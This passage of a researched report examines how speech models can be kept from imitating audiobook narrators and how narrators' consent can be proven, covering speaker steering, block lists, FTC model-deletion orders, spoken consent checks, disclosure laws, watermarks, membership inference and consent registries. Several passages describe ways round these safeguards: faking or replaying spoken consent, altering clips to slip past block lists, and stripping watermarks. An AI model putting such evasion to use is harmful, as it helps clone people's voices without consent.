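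In tests, speakers in the training data were somewhat harder to suppress than speakers outside it. With one speaker removed, the best separation scores were 0.95 for the first group and 0.99 for the second. Retraining a model without a narrator's voice might therefore make it slightly easier to prevent imitation of her later, though retraining does little by itself.

### Steering and blocking

A developer can also leave the weights alone and intervene when someone requests speech. Lee and colleagues alter the activations, the numbers that a model calculates while generating speech. They average the activations for 30 other speakers and find the direction in which the narrator's differ from that average. The system then reduces her activations along that direction:

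new activations = A − 1.2 × (A · S) × S

A is the original activations, and S is the direction, scaled to length one. The system does this only in the layers and steps where her voice differs most from the average.

The system needs no training and doesn't alter requests for other voices, so those voices stay exactly as they were. For ten speakers from F5-TTS's training data, similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477. For ten people outside it, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488, while word errors rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. The voices are only partly disguised, and some listeners might still recognize a familiar narrator. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* had already reported a reduction from 0.678 to 0.186 for speech from outside VoiceBox's training data, although Lee and colleagues describe their method as the first to cover people outside the training data.

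Blocking is simpler. The company stores an embedding for each person who has opted out, compares every reference clip that customers upload with these embeddings, and refuses any that match. Each check needs little computing, and the company can add a name to the list immediately. In practice, steering needs the same kind of check, because the system has to detect when to apply it.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a version of blocking that replaced matching clips with a permitted speaker's voice. At the software's standard threshold of 0.86, it replaced so many clips that permitted speakers' similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the same as for the blocked speaker. When the researchers told the system who was speaking, permitted speakers' similarity stayed at 0.87, and separation was 0.90 or 0.91 whether they blocked one, 15 or 100 people. Blocking can therefore work for long lists of speakers,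 which unlearning so far can't, but it depends on accurate voice recognition. A company with better software or a better threshold could get much better results.

To use a block list to stop other people from copying a narrator's voice, a company has to keep a measurement that identifies the voice and also measure every customer's clip. In Illinois, the company would probably need signed releases for both measurements. The check protects the narrator only on the company's own servers, since anyone who can download the model can run it without the check. A user might also alter a clip until it no longer matches.

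### Orders to delete models

US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2019 the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from information it had collected without the necessary notice and consent, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel.

The US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company, gave it 90 days to delete any models or algorithms, including facial recognition technology, "developed in whole or in part using" improperly collected user data (Mintz, 2024). In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed that it had deleted them.

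If the words "in whole or in part" were applied to speech, a developer that had improperly collected only the narrator's ten hours might have to destroy a model trained on 581,000 hours. If it had trained the model in separable parts, it could argue for deleting only the part trained on her recordings.

The FTC's closest case to a voice model concerned Alexa. Amazon had to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice recordings and location data, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions for Violations* (2023). The proposed order also barred Amazon from using the deleted voice data to create or improve any data product, Claims Journal (2023) reported. This restricts future training but does not require Amazon to destroy its existing speech models. The FTC was stricter with Ring, Amazon's home camera company, which had to delete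 algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to CyberScoop.

Amazon denied breaking the law but settled both cases. Federal judges had to approve the settlements, but because Amazon had agreed to the terms, they didn't have to decide whether destroying a model was a proportionate remedy. The FTC brings such cases on the public's behalf. A narrator can complain to the agency, but she can't sue for the same order herself.

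As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ordered a company to delete a voice model, although the Illinois plaintiffs are asking for such an order. The Berlin and Beijing courts awarded money.

In February 2026 the Delhi High Court temporarily barred several AI platforms from misusing singer Jubin Nautiyal's voice and singing style, according to Supreme Today's *Delhi High Court Shields Singer Jubin Nautiyal's Voice and Image*. The court issued the order before hearing from the platforms. A platform could probably comply by deleting its replica of him and blocking clips of his voice, without changing its base model.

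## Proving that consent was given and kept to

A narrator usually has to take a company's word for how it uses her voice, whether she gave, refused or withdrew permission. To check, she can look for evidence in the consent records from the day someone uploaded her recording, in the developer's accounts and disclosures, or in the audio itself.

### Reading a consent statement aloud

In March 2025 the non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of voice-cloning tools from six companies, using existing recordings of one of its employees. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Anyone with a copy of an audiobook could make that declaration without the narrator's consent. Consumer Reports'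 *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* urged companies to add a technical check that the speaker agrees.

The usual proof of consent is a recorded statement by the speaker. Under Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* instructions, the speaker makes two recordings of up to ten seconds each. One is the sample to copy, and in the other she reads a fixed sentence saying that she owns the voice and consents to Google using it "to create a synthetic voice model". Google supplies the sentence for 30 languages and regional variants and accepts no other wording. Microsoft uses a sentence with blanks for the speaker's name and the company that will use her voice, and checks that the same person recorded the statement and the sample.

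| Service | What the speaker reads | Whom or what the statement names | Is her voice compared with the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chirp 3 | A fixed sentence | Google | Not stated in the instructions |
| Microsoft | A fixed sentence with blanks | The speaker and the company using the voice | Yes |
| OpenAI | A fixed sentence | OpenAI | Yes |
| Speechify | A new phrase each time | Depends on the phrase | Yes |
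| Hugging Face's demonstration | A new sentence each time | The speech model | No need, because the statement is also the sample |

Google very probably compares the two Chirp 3 recordings. When Google launched an earlier product for custom voices, Barnes (2022) explained in *Google Cloud Text-to-Speech API now supports custom voices* that the spoken sentence was there to verify that voice actors had made the recordings.

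Even a perfect match proves little about what the speaker agreed to. Suppose the narrator of *The Salt Road* lets her publisher make a replica to correct up to 200 words, as the narrow contract allows, and reads Google's sentence aloud. The same recording would pass the check if the publisher then used the replica for a whole sequel, because the sentence doesn't mention a book, a time limit or the publisher. Microsoft's sentence names the company, but the speaker says only that she is "aware" of what the company will do, which is weaker than agreeing to it. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* says that the company separately requires its customers by contract to get the speaker's consent. Microsoft's software never examines that consent, although it is the agreement that matters.

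The consent check also happens only once. Google converts the sample into a voice cloning key, which the customer stores. Customers can make as many keys as they like, and several devices can use the same key at once. A narrator who can prove she consented to the first key still cannot count the copies or find out what they have been used to read. OpenAI lets a customer use one consent recording for several voices if the same actor is making repeated attempts, but it rejects a recording made for a different project.

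Speechify has changed its method since the Consumer Reports test. Until September 2026, a business using its software could clone a voice by sending the speaker's name and email address. The speaker must now read out a single-use phrase that expires quickly. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the company transcribes the recording, checks the words and the voice, and keeps the recording as the record of consent. Speechify gave customers less than its standard 12 months to switch because it considered unchecked cloning a safety liability. Voices cloned under the old rules still work, including any cloned without the speaker's knowledge.

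### How to fake a spoken consent

Someone who obtains a recording of a narrator reading a fixed consent sentence can reuse that recording. Using a new sentence each time prevents this. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a language model writes a sentence of about 20 words that names the speech model and adds a remark about something like the weather. The system then clones the voice from that same recording, so nobody can pair one person's consent with another person's sample.

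Neither design stops someone from generating the consent statement with a different cloning tool. Hugging Face acknowledges this and recommends accepting only live microphone recordings. That makes the trick less convenient, but someone could still play a generated clip into a microphone. The voice comparison would not help much, since a good clone is designed to sound like the person in the sample.

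Some companies also have good reasons to accept uploaded statements. Descript allows them for users creating a clone for somebody else or for someone who can't record in its software, which could include a narrator working from her own studio. A company that wants stronger proof could contact the narrator through her agent or her verified account, as ACX does when it invites her to make a replica.

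### Voices that never go through the check

Spoken consent applies when a customer asks to copy a particular voice, but not when a developer collects recordings to train the base model. The narrators suing Google in Illinois emphasize this contrast in their complaint.

OpenAI now also lets customers create a voice without a sample, by typing a description such as a calm adult voice with a mid-range pitch and a smooth, warm tone. OpenAI asks for no consent recording, which is reasonable insofar as the customer isn't copying anyone, and it forbids requests to imitate a named person. But the model must have learned what a smooth, warm voice sounds like from recordings of people, and this process includes no record of whether they agreed.

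A developer could fairly easily extend spoken consent checks to commercial audiobooks. A prolific narrator could read one statement listing her titles, and speaker-recognition software could compare it with every recording credited to her. The comparison would take far less computing than training the model. Checking podcasts with unnamed guests would be much harder.

### Contributor lists and audits

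For proof concerning base models, the Ethovox agreement relies on written records that others can inspect. SAG-AFTRA must receive a list of the performers within 60 days of their recordings going into the model, with each person's name, dates of employment and percentage of the revenue share. With each payment to them, Ethovox must report the amount and sources of that quarter's revenue. If the union asks for an audit, Ethovox has 90 days to provide access to its unredacted accounts.

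From these records, a performer who supplied five hours and has a share of 0.5% can work out that the model contains 1,000 hours of performers' audio. If the union knows that the listed performers recorded only 800 hours between them, something is wrong. The union can also check that the shares add up to 100% and that the licence income in the reports matches the accounts. Ethovox can't avoid paying performers by licensing the model for something other than money, because it then owes them a percentage of the estimated value.

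The list is much stronger evidence that the people on it are in the model than that no one else is. A developer that secretly added scraped audiobooks would leave those narrators off. The audit clause covers records relating to payments and doesn't expressly give the union access to the training files, so an auditor might not discover this. The agreement also treats licences and similar records as confidential, which could limit what the union may tell individual performers. A licence report would show that an audiobook company, for example, had paid for the model, but not which audiobooks the company made with it.

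### What disclosure laws reveal

The EU and California both require some developers to publish information about their training data. Most narrators would not be able to tell from this information whether a developer used their recordings.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The developer names the large public datasets it used. For scraped material, it lists the domains that supplied the most data, generally the top 10%. For recordings licensed from rights holders, it has to disclose little more than that the licences exist and what type of data they cover.

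If an audiobook publisher sold its catalogue to a developer, the developer could therefore say in its summary only that it had licensed audio. If the developer downloaded audiobooks from a website, the narrator might learn the site's name but not whether her book was among the files. The developer of a model that only reads text aloud could also argue that the duty doesn't apply, because the Commission's guidelines exclude models limited to a narrow task and give speech transcription as an example.

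California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI more broadly, including systems that generate only audio. Developers must publish a high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. They can give the amount of data as a general range. "Licensed audiobooks from several publishers" might satisfy much of this, but a narrator who had worked for those publishers could only suspect, and not prove, that their recordings were used.

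Volunteer readers for LibriVox may find it easier than professionals to learn whether their recordings were used. LibriSpeech, a public dataset made from LibriVox recordings, includes a file listing each reader's name and the number of minutes they contributed. If a developer discloses that it trained on LibriSpeech, a volunteer can look for her name in that file. Commercial developers could publish a similar list for audiobooks, whose narrators are already credited by name, but these laws don't require it.

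A narrator in Europe would do better to send a subject access request, the method Equity has encouraged. The company then has to look for data about her instead of describing its datasets in general terms. It can still answer that it cannot identify her in its data, and she would struggle to show otherwise.

### Watermarks and file histories

Technical tests could help when paperwork is missing or unreliable. An audio watermark is a faint pattern that listeners can't hear but software can detect. AudioSeal, a watermarking system from Meta, can hide a 16-bit message in speech, enough to distinguish 65,536 replicas. If a platform gave each replica its own number and linked that number to a consent record, a narrator who found a suspicious audiobook could find out which replica had generated it and who had approved the job.

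This works only if the watermark survives. *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025) tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 types of distortion, including ordinary audio processing and AI tools that re-create the sound, and found that none withstood them all. Detection would probably be reliable for files sold through normal shops, because an audiobook platform has no reason to attack a watermark deliberately. But somebody selling a stolen voice would want to remove the watermark or use a model that never adds one.

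A watermark might also reveal what a developer trained on. In *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2024), researchers trained a music model on watermarked recordings and could then detect the watermark in the model's output. Even after the model was trained further, the detector recognized more than 75% of the generated audio while wrongly flagging only one unmarked clip in 1,000. But the researchers had marked all the training data, so a narrator who marked only her own ten hours in a 581,000-hour collection could not expect a detection rate anywhere near that.

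Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that describes how the file was made. In the most widely used standard, C2PA, the software that creates or edits the file adds a digital signature, which identifies the signer and makes later changes to the record detectable. The signature doesn't prove that the record is true, so a company could sign a false claim of consent. The record also tends to disappear when a platform converts the audio to another format, so an audiobook without one could still be legitimate. OpenAI tells customers to preserve provenance data and watermarks, but it can't easily check whether they do.

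The EU AI Act also requires companies that generate synthetic audio to mark it as artificial in a machine-readable form. The mark doesn't have to identify the speaker or show that she consented.

### Testing whether a model learned from a recording

A narrator who has no records from the developer might try testing the model itself for evidence that it was trained on her recordings. Cai and colleagues' tests scored between 0.80 and 0.90 for individual recordings. Those scores measure how well a test ranks recordings, but a court would want to know how often a developer would be wrongly accused.

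Assume that the test's results form two bell curves of equal width, one for recordings used in training and one for the rest. If a narrator sets the threshold so that only 1% of unused recordings trigger a false alarm, a test scoring 0.90 would detect about 30% of the recordings the developer used, and a test scoring 0.80 would detect about 13%. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 recordings, of which the developer used 50. The better test would correctly flag about 15 and wrongly flag about ten, so roughly two in five of the flagged recordings would not have been used. These figures are illustrative and apply to models fine-tuned on small collections. Detecting a recording in a large base model is likely to be harder.

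*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (2024) argues that outside researchers can't tell how likely a test is to wrongly identify a particular recording as training data. They would need the same model trained without that recording, and nobody outside the company can make one. Researchers often use newer recordings for comparison, since the model can't have trained on those, but the test may then detect differences in microphones or narration styles rather than signs of training.

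The paper suggests planting random material before publication. A narrator could record 100 slightly different versions of her closing credits, publish one chosen at random and keep the other 99 private. If a developer's model later scored the published version as more familiar than all the others, the chance of that happening by luck would be one in 100. Repeating this across several audiobooks could make a coincidence much less likely. The method doesn't work for books she has already released, and a single sentence may well have no measurable effect on a large model. She would also need the model's internal scores for each version, which a developer would probably hand over only if a court ordered it to.

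### Registries of permissions

Contracts and consent recordings are kept in private files that other companies can't check. A public registry could let a narrator state her wishes once for every developer. The Human Consent Registry, whose founders include the actor Cate Blanchett, opened on 23 June 2026 at an event in the European Parliament. It is free, and people verify their identity before marking AI use of their name, face, voice and movements as allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. Software turns each choice into a signal that AI systems can read, according to RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026). RSL Media, the non-profit behind the registry, has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation.

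Developers don't have to consult the registry. It can't compel anyone to honour its entries, as The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) pointed out two days after the launch. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches Human Consent Registry to Help Protect Your Likeness* says that users hand over a lot of personal data for a request that companies may ignore.

Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) describes a registry entry as documented proof of a person's wishes, which could still support a claim under existing law. The law firm thinks the NO FAKES bill, which senators revised in May 2026 but had not passed by June, could make the registry much more important. A developer that failed to check it might then appear to have knowingly disregarded a person's rights.

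The registry started with identity and planned to add creative works later, which could produce conflicting entries for audiobooks. A narrator could prohibit any use of her voice while her publisher, as owner of the recording, marked the same audiobook as available for training. Venable notes that the standard doesn't specify how to treat works made for hire or works with several owners. A careful developer would follow the stricter entry, but another could cite the publisher's entry as permission.

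Support for the Human Consent Registry so far comes mainly from people who want protection. Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* lists 12 supporters, including Meryl Streep, Tom Hanks and the talent agency CAA, but no speech developer. It gives no figures for how many people have registered or how often AI companies check their entries. RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* describes one rival system, an identity registry called HAND ID, which launched in 2024 and became part of an international technical standard a year later. A developer that wanted to respect everyone's wishes might have to search several registries and decide what to do when their entries conflicted.

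The Japanese organization AILAS issues an ID for a voice replica after confirming that the speaker knew about it and agreed to specific terms. It has persuaded at least one speech company, ElevenLabs, to connect its registry to a product. ElevenLabs has added a field for the ID to its Voice Library, with a link to the registry's conditions and exclusions, such as limits on commercial use. Customers can therefore see the evidence when choosing a voice, which makes them much more likely to read it. The arrangement is still voluntary, and a voice without an ID can stay in the library.

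The Japan Actors Union and the trading company Itochu are planning a database, provisionally called J-VOX-PRO, that would store the voices of several thousand performers, link their stated wishes to the contracts for each use, and match performers with companies that want to license a voice (Japan Actors Union, 2025). The union would help performers who discovered misuse. Itochu says the partners are also researching watermarks and voice recognition to trace recordings. Developers would have a practical reason to use the database because it would supply the audio as well as the permissions, but it would have no effect on a developer that already had the recordings from somewhere else.

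### What the listener sees

Almost none of this evidence is visible once an audiobook goes on sale. Audible names Virtual Voice as the narrator of books made with Amazon's stock voices, but listeners can learn only that the narration is synthetic from that credit or from Spotify's label.

ACX's credit for replicas comes closest to disclosing consent, because ACX produces a book with a narrator's replica only after the narrator accepts the job. But listeners would have to know that rule to infer consent from the credit. The book trade's ONIX codes don't record whether a speaker agreed.

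A shop could ask for a registry ID with the audio file and display the ID beside the narrator's credit. It would need to recheck the ID later, since permissions can expire and Amazon reserves the right to change an audiobook's voice after publication. Even then, the ID would cover only the voice that listeners hear, not the recordings that trained the base model.
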